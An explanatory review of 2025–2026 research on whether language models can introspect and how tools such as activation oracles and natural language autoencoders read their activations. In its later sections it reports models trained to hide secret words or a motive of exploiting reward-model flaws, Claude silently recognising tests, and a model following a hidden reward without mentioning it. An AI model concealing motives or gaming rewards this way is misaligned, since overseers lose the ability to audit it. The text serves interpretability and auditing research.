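1. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and the researcher records its activations at one layer just before it replies. He subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a steering vector, a direction in the activations that stands for bread.
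2. The researcher tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its network and will do so in some trials.
3. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. While the model processes the question and replies, he adds the steering vector to its activations.
5. He repeats the question without adding anything and compares the answers.

The fourth step is a simple addition:

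h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, v for the steering vector and α for the strength of the injection. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three. If the activations are (4, 1, 3) for bread and (1, 1, 2) for the average word, v is their difference, (3, 0, 1). Adding v at strength 2 to activations of (2, 5, 1) gives (8, 5, 3).

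Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 words. He counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement matters because a steered model tends to talk about the concept anyway and could notice the odd word in its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

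The 20% rate is for injections at the best strength and in the best layer, which is about two-thirds of the way through the network. The model usually failed to detect weak injections, while strong ones dominated its reply or made it incoherent. In one failure, Opus 4.1 received the vector for "ocean" and said that it detected no injected thought, but the vector visibly influenced its reply, which added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

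An injection might also make a model say yes to everything. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. Any details a model adds beyond detecting the injection and naming the concept are less trustworthy. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", which the experiment cannot confirm.

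The model also did much worse when nobody had told it about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies showed signs of the injected concept. An examiner has the same disadvantage when she hasn't thought of an influence and can only ask an open question.

### Did you mean to say that?

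Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". Then he asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Normally the model called it an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations from the earlier sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word.

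Injecting a different word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. The model's answer about its intention therefore depended partly on what its activations contained before the word appeared, which an outsider with only the transcript could not know. But once the model accepted the word as its own, it also made up a reason for choosing it, and that reason had no basis in its internal state.

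In two further experiments, Lindsey tested how well models keep thoughts apart from text. Models could often name a concept injected while they read a sentence and still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection had not simply made them misread it. He also told models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence. Their activations resembled the vector for "aquariums" more closely than when he told them not to think about aquariums, although the resemblance was often above its normal level in that case too. This shows that models have some control over their internal states, but a model could have such control without being able to report those states.

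### Where the ability comes from

Lindsey did not establish how the models detected injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in models with public weights, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They tested 500 concepts and used four measures to separate abilities that a single success rate would combine.

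| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Trials with an injection in which the model claims to detect one |
| False-positive rate | Trials without an injection in which the model claims to detect one |
| Introspection rate | Trials with an injection in which the model detects it and names the concept |
| Forced identification rate | Trials with an injection in which the model names the concept after the researchers have started its reply with a claim of detection |

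A high detection rate doesn't show that a model can observe its internal states if the false-positive rate is just as high. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers carried no information about its internal state.

To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. After training on example replies, the model still claimed to detect an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. The ability appeared at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, although nobody had set out to teach it. This stage trains the model on pairs of replies, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The detection rate then exceeded the false-positive rate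 by 9.8 percentage points. Training on only the better replies did not have this effect, so the ability seems to come from the comparison within each pair. The subject of the pairs made little difference.

Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability. Earlier researchers found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts, so they removed this direction from Gemma. At a fairly low injection strength, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the introspection rate from 4.6% to 24.1%. The false positive rate also rose, from 0% to 7.3%.

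A denial from an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to report. But even a small rise in false positives matters if the thing being detected is rare. If half of all trials contain an injection, about 90% of the altered model's claims to detect one are correct. If only 1 in 100 trials contains an injection, about 8% are correct. The paper does not report these two figures, which follow from the measured rates. A second method, which added a single trained vector to every run, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on 100 new concepts without any false positives.

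The mechanism they found in Gemma has two stages. Its parts are "features", patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of content:

- Features just after the injected layer respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands, and each responds to only some kinds of injection. One that normally responds to geological terms, for instance, becomes active when the researchers inject "granite".
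- Features in later layers promote the answer "no". These gates are most active when nothing is unusual, and the evidence carriers suppress them. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "yes".

To test this account, the researchers injected concepts but returned the leading gates to their normal activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Forced identification fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network. Features that promote "yes" had almost no effect on detection, which suggests that the model denies an injection by default unless enough evidence overrides this.

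### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

If detection and identification use different mechanisms, a model may notice an injection and be wrong about its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found this pattern in two of the largest models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The study used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14% of trials. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, though there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. A model with a false-positive rate of almost 10% could produce no false positives in 30 trials by chance.

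"Apple" was the most common wrong answer from both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3% of Llama's. Both models tended to give common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong answers should have been related to it, such as "trombone" when the injected concept was "trumpet". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

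The researchers attribute the correct answers to the steering itself, which makes a model increasingly likely to mention the concept as it writes. Two further results fit this explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies, whereas correct ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later layers.

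The researchers' control questions show how easily an examiner could be misled. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, they injected concepts and asked whether it felt like it had hands. It said yes 29% of the time. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies. At this and similar settings, Qwen reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made these false claims, so a tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

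This pattern resembles the one Nisbett and Wilson described in people. In the loan decision, a model might correctly report an unusual influence but then name debt as the cause, because debt is the obvious answer, as "apple" was for Qwen. An examiner could treat such a report as a reason to run experiments and ignore the cause the model gives. She couldn't rely on getting a warning, though, because a sentence about religion is ordinary text, and nothing in these experiments shows that it would disturb a model's activations the way an injected vector does.

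### Introspection or a reaction to anything odd

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even successful detection may not be introspection. Lindsey compared normal trials with injected ones, so "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. A correct answer therefore cannot show which of the two the model responds to.

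Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials with an unusual prompt and no injection. In these trials, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's main result, with few false positives in normal trials, but they often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. One could defend this answer, since telling a model what to obsess over is in a sense planting a thought, so the researchers also offered a separate option for manipulation through the prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nobody had intervened.

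They object to inferring introspection from correct answers. They do not conclude that the models lack introspection, and they could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. It would often be right, but few people would say that it was observing its own thoughts. The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found is more elaborate, but it also detects unusual activity, so the two studies are compatible. They differ over whether such a detector should be called introspection. For someone who wants to know why a model made a decision, the name matters less than the detector's inability to identify causes reliably.

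Small models may lack the detector. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a study of small models with public weights, examined how injection changed the scores for "yes" and "no" in Llama 3.1 8B. It found that, across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection shifted the scores towards "yes" just as much for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. A general tendency to agree therefore explained the whole result. The paper acknowledges that larger models may differ, as Lindsey's own control suggests.

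Results also depend on the kind of state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state of pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still read it from the model's activations as it formed its answer. The model could be trained to name the state without error. Without that training, only one of the ways of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, and the excess was 2.2 percentage points. A model can therefore fail to report a state that affects its behaviour and is present when it answers.

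It is hard to say how much of this is inability and how much is a lack of prompting or practice. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a prompt with accurate information about how introspection works raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and to name 71.2% of new concepts. That training also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

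### What counts as privileged access

Someone who sees only the conversation cannot see an injected vector, so detecting one requires information that this person lacks. But the input offers clues to most things people want to know about a model. In one type of experiment, researchers derive labels from a model's activations as it reads sentences, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. Success does not necessarily show that the model can observe its activations, because Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only representations of the input words, before any further processing, did as well as the models. When the researchers used labels that did not follow the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell to near the level of always choosing the more common label.

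A stricter test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. As Lindsey recounts, the models predicted themselves better, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of privileged access. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and a model is most similar to itself. They found no additional advantage for a model predicting itself after accounting for similarity.

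Part of this dispute is about definitions. Comsa and Shanahan proposed what Lederman and Mahowald describe as a "thin" definition of introspection, and Song and colleagues argued for a "thicker" one. Under the thicker definition, a model introspects only if its report is more reliable than anything a third party could obtain with the same or less computation. This definition suits a digital psychologist, who gains little from questioning a model if she can learn as much from a similar model or a simple classifier.

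Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the comparison to a model's internal workings. They started with features of Llama 3.1 8B and descriptions of what activates each one. For example, a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" is described as "city names". They trained several models to produce these descriptions from the feature's direction alone, which they inserted in place of an ordinary input token. They then tested the models on new features, and also on whole sets of activations and the differences between them, neither of which was used in training.

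The table shows scores out of 100. For new features, a language model judged how closely each description matched the existing one. For the other two tests, the score is 100 times the correlation between where the description predicts activity and where activity occurs.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
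| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself much better than the larger Llama or Qwen explained it, especially outside the material used in training, but its two close relatives explained it about as well. Li and colleagues also found that the more similar an explainer was to the target model, the better it explained the target's features. Song and colleagues would predict these results. Any model that represents information in the same way as the target seems to have the advantage, so a close relative could serve as the examiner.

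Some of the target model's advantage also comes from not needing its activations translated. A model with a different internal format cannot use these activations directly, so Qwen and the larger Llama needed an extra component to convert them. The larger Llama scored 63.9 on new features when this component started from random numbers, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained it to align the two formats. Better translation might narrow the gap further. Using the target model itself still has a practical benefit, because it needs little training data. Trained on 0.8% of the examples, it matched the copying method trained on all of them.

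Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether removing part of an input would change the target model's answer, which is close to what the loan applicant wants to know. Models again did better at explaining themselves. But researchers first had to run experiments to get the correct answers, as with the training methods that reward faithful explanations.

Plunkett and colleagues came even closer to the applicant's question by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using a randomly generated weight for each attribute. According to Lindsey, the models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and practice at reporting improved their accuracy. Because the weights were random, a model could not have guessed them from what people usually care about. The experiment resembles the one in which Morris and colleagues asked people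 how they had chosen a home to rent, except that here the researchers set the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling what they learned about themselves in training rather than observing a decision as they made it. An applicant might not mind, as long as the reported weight for debt was right. But remembered self-knowledge describes a general policy, which may not match how the model decided her case. The trained weights also applied only to attributes the model was meant to consider, not to something like a stray sentence about religion.

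### Which internal contents a model can report

Anthropic's work on a "global workspace", published in July 2026, offers an explanation of why models can report only some of what they compute. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's processing happens outside awareness, and that a small part becomes available for speech and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it widely. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something that works similarly in Claude, mostly in Sonnet 4.5.

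They started by finding the directions in the model's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. To do this, they calculated how a small change at one layer affects the final layer and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text. The resulting tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

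word scores ≈ W × J × h

Here h is the activations at the chosen layer, J is the average effect of that layer on the last one, and W is the weights that turn the model's final activations into token scores. The full method also rescales the numbers before applying W. The highest-scoring words are those the activations make the model more likely to say. Usually about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues call the space of such combinations the J-space.

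Changing the contents of the J-space changes what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby.

Most of the model's information about a concept lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and the inside part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. They then repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. The 5% disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. Experiments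 with injected thoughts gave similar results, which may help explain why models can report some injections much more easily than others.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues regard it as an incomplete picture of whatever workspace the model has. Their main experiments are on Anthropic's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one. The researchers also take no position on whether Claude has experiences, although Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) counts more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in their paper.

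The most important experiments for anyone who asks a model to explain itself are those in which its report did not match its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the J-space direction for Spanish with the one for French. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the representation that determined its report did not determine which language it wrote in.

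Asking a question can also bring new information into the J-space. In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It ended its lines in the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model correctly answered 46 characters. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model ended a line. An examiner who asked why a line had ended where it did could therefore get the correct length from a representation that had played no part in ending the line.

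## Translating a model's internal activity into words

Researchers can also train a second model to interpret a model's activations instead of relying on the model's own account. The second model receives numbers recorded inside the first and either describes them in ordinary language or answers questions about them. An examiner could ask the second model what the loan model was representing when it processed the sentence about religion, even if the loan model never mentions religion. But the answer is also fluent text, and the examiner still has to check whether it is true.

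An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation into a few directions from a large dictionary that the tool learns in training. A person or a language model then names each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, a name can predict when a direction is active but describe only something that tends to occur alongside what the direction represents. The dictionary is also incomplete, and a list of its active entries doesn't show how they are related. If "religion" and "financial risk" are both active, the model may be connecting them, or the application may just mention both. A tool that describes activations in full sentences can state such a connection, even when the model hasn't made it.

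### Putting questions to an activation oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers to answer any question about an activation. An activation oracle is a copy of the subject model with extra training for this task. Suppose the researchers record three activations from layer 18 while the subject reads a film review. They then give the oracle the prompt "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The first three question marks are placeholders. At an early layer of the oracle's network, the researchers add one recorded activation at each placeholder:

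h′ = h + |h| × v ÷ |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and the vertical bars mean length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, keeping its direction, and adds it to h. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), then v becomes (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). This resembles Lindsey's concept injection, except that the oracle was trained to read the added activation.

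The practice consisted of about a million examples of three kinds:

- The subject has an instruction to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that instruction.
- The subject reads a text, and the oracle answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a statement is true.
- The oracle receives the activations for a short stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after it.

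In all of these, the researchers could get the right answers from text they already had. The tests were harder because the subject had learned the answer in further training, and it did not appear in the text. One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The researchers recorded activations while someone tried to get the word out of the model, then asked the oracle what the word was. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, the subject followed a secret instruction received in encoded form. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier methods.

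These scores are impressive for an oracle that was never trained on activations from the altered models, but it still missed most of the secret words. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than the much cruder method of having the model complete a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for hidden misalignment, or harmful tendencies that don't appear in ordinary conversation. They trained six models partly on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. For each model, they subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's on the same harmless prompt, gave the oracle the difference and asked what was happening in the text. An auditing agent used the answer to guess how the model had changed. The guesses scored about 2 out of 5 on average, which matched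 a specialised method that required more tuning. A guess earned 2 points for identifying the subject of the training, such as risky finance, and would have earned more for recognising that something was wrong with the model. However, most of the six models behaved normally outside that subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

### Better answers and a blind spot

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express doubt. Other researchers complained that the answers were vague. An answer like "The model is working through a problem" is hard to refute because it is nearly always true.

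*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., June 2026) reported four changes to the oracle's training. The most useful was a new set of questions. To produce them, another model split a subject's chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations. The oracle also received activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, trained on text the subject had written, and received the activations at twice the strength. Together, these changes raised the score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. A separate score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gain in ability as marginal, and say that in many cases a person could learn as much by reading the chain of thought.

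The paper also describes a simple way to identify the more reliable answers, which is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the replies agree. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this filter and 94.3% of the time on the answers the filter kept, but it kept an answer for only 19.4% of the questions. Out of 100 questions, an examiner would therefore get about 18 right answers and 1 wrong one, instead of 47 right and 53 wrong. The filter is useful if a false accusation does serious harm and a missed secret does not.

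An oracle's answers can also understate what it can detect. Oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. On a test of sycophancy, one was right only half the time, no better than chance. But when the researchers compared pairs of cases, one sycophantic and one not, the oracle's score for "yes" relative to "no" was higher for the sycophantic case 83% of the time.

Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that an oracle read a particular model less well after training on that model's activations. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on each version and compared how often different oracles named the word. The clearest results came from the versions that gave helpful hints and were trained only on the secret-word game.

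| Oracle's training | Named the exact word |
|---|---|
| Activations from the original model, with no secret | 94% |
| Activations from a model with a different secret | 71% |
| Activations from a model with the same secret | 35% |

Each oracle had trouble mainly with the word it was trained on. When a single model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on "leaf" assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while an oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. A simple classifier could identify the missing word from the oracle's own activations, so the word was still present inside the oracle. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's training in a group of middle layers, the word became more likely to appear in its answers again.

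One possible reason is that the secret appeared in every training example, so it never helped the oracle tell one answer from another. The study covers one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all requests for the secret. The result still gives an examiner reason to be careful. If a lender's model represents religion in every application it handles, an oracle trained on that model could learn to leave religion out of its answers, and the omission would look like evidence of fairness.

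### Reading the state or rebuilding the text

An oracle may mention religion even if the loan model did not use it. Activations contain a great deal of information about the text the model has just read, so an oracle may recover part of that text, such as a reference to a mosque, and infer what a loan officer might think. Researchers call this text inversion. The answer then reflects the oracle's reasoning about the application rather than anything the loan model did with it.

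In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), researchers trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then answered the test questions from the rebuilt text. On half the tasks, this worked as well as the usual method of reading activations, even though the rebuilt text was imperfect. High scores on those tasks therefore don't show that the usual method has found anything beyond the input.

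The secret-word tests avoid the problem because the secret is not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues ran another such test with models that had learned facts about 100 fictional people. The input was only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle might have to say which food she liked best. Oracles for models with public weights answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without the special training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered correctly 35% of the time. The oracles do recover some information that is not in the text, but much less than the scores on ordinary reading tasks suggest.

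*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses text inversion as its method. One model rebuilds the text from the activation without being given any question, so a leading question can't influence this step. A second model then answers the question from the rebuilt text alone. If the answer is wrong, an examiner can compare the rebuilt text with the original to find where the error came from.

### Describing an activation without a question

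Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) also describe activations without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents the method. An NLA consists of two models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. If the new activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information.

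The researchers used the rhyme about the carrot to show how this works. An activation from Claude Opus 4.6 goes through the following steps:

1. Opus 4.6 reads the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers record its activation at the line break, about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser, a trained copy of Opus 4.6, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in the place of one token. It writes four or five short passages. In this case they mention comic verse, a carrot and a line that will probably end in "rabbit".
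3. The reconstructor, a trained copy of the network's layers up to the one where the activation came from, reads only this description and produces a new activation.
4. A program measures the distance between the two activations.

During training, the NLA repeats these steps on a large collection of other texts. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small distance, while the reconstructor learns to get closer from the same descriptions. Both are trying to reduce the same quantity:

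reconstruction error = average of |h − ĥ|²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstructed one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation

Suppose an activation is (5, 2), its reconstruction is (4, 2) and the average activation is (2, 1), leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity. The activation's squared distance is 1 from the reconstruction and 10 from the average, so the fraction explained is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

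Neither formula requires the description to be readable or meaningful. In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts, and later penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. They had asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read each text, and they admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". This first stage of training alone gave a fraction explained of 0.3 to 0.4. Because the verbaliser began by imitating another model's guesses about what a model might think, its descriptions could have sounded like thoughts even if the later training had taught it nothing.

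Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the description of the rhyme by changing it. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. They added the difference, as a steering vector, to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. In one run, the next line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd or incoherent.

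This shows that the vector affected the rhyme, but a vector made from descriptions full of mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. To avoid that weakness, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model with a vector made from the difference between the two descriptions. It then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, although the edit had not named any number.

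Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react to it as it would to a new instruction that penalised even numbers. The state would then be a cause of the choice, but not necessarily a belief. The weaker reading is enough for someone who wants to know whether the reward affected the answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public API.

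### What the descriptions turned up in Claude

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognises a test without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, had the NLA describe the activations there, and counted the response if at least one description referred to an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports such references in 16% of tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned a test there. They also appeared on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of conversations with real users.

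The method takes fifty readings per response, and each one could be a false alarm. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would be flagged from these errors alone. The low figure for real conversations shows that mistakes are rarer than this in ordinary use, but they could be more common in tests, where the text is more likely to resemble an exam.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also changed the conditions. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when they steered Opus 4.6 towards the idea of a test, and less often when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 sets of tests. These results are good evidence that the NLA picks up something that distinguishes tests from real use. That something may be a belief that someone is testing the model, or only a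 sense that the prompt looks artificial, since either would respond to these changes in the same way. The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Claude openly mentioned a test in more responses than the NLA flagged, because the responses were long and the sample usually missed the part with the mention.

In another experiment, an auditing agent had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit these flaws, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An agent with an NLA and no access to the training data identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3% of attempts,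 even with other tools for reading activations. A sparse autoencoder could identify chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting the behaviours.

The agent did clearly better with the NLA but still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Success also depended on which layer the NLA read. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the odd preferences, but not the idea of a flawed reward model. The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the model's training data, but not agents that could search only the pre-training documents, because these found the invented research almost immediately.

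NLAs were more immediately useful as a source of hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. In one conversation, the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when vodka was replaced with champagne. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

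In a second case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that earlier answer. A separate method, which traces the influence of one feature on another, supported this account. In both cases the researchers drew a hypothesis from the descriptions and confirmed it with other evidence, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs.

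Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the secret-word game in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave an NLA the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of its original version. The NLA's descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, and training the NLA further on such differences improved the results.

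### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often make false claims about the text, and that the rate hardly changed during training. In the rhyme example, the NLA quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. General themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

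Anyone can check these claims against the text, but a claim that the model "wants to avoid detection" can't be checked that way. Anthropic warns that claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong in the same way. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions, and for independent evidence, before trusting them.

A false detail can survive because the reconstructor can work from a description that is only partly true. Similarly, a witness who describes a tall man with a red beard and a limp may lead the police to the right man even if he has no limp. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested for this effect in one publicly released NLA by running pairs of descriptions through the reconstructor and checking which produced an activation closer to the real one. The activation from the NLA's own description was closer than those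 from descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the NLA's description was compared with a version of itself containing one false claim about the conversation, its activation was closer only 60.2% of the time.

With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, the true rate could be from about 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The result comes from a draft paper about a single NLA, and Denamganaï treated the NLA's own description as true, although it may have contained errors too. Even so, it shows how a description can identify an activation almost perfectly while the quality of the reconstruction is little guide to whether any one sentence is accurate. Having another model reword a description made little difference, so the two parts of the NLA had not developed a private code.

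*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also argues for judging each claim separately. The researchers generated stories and marketplace scenes from fixed templates so that they knew exactly what each activation could contain and could check every claim without using another model as a judge.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the false claims directly. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and, in a short final stage, had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones. The descriptions became considerably more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and cautious, because a verbaliser can avoid errors by claiming less.

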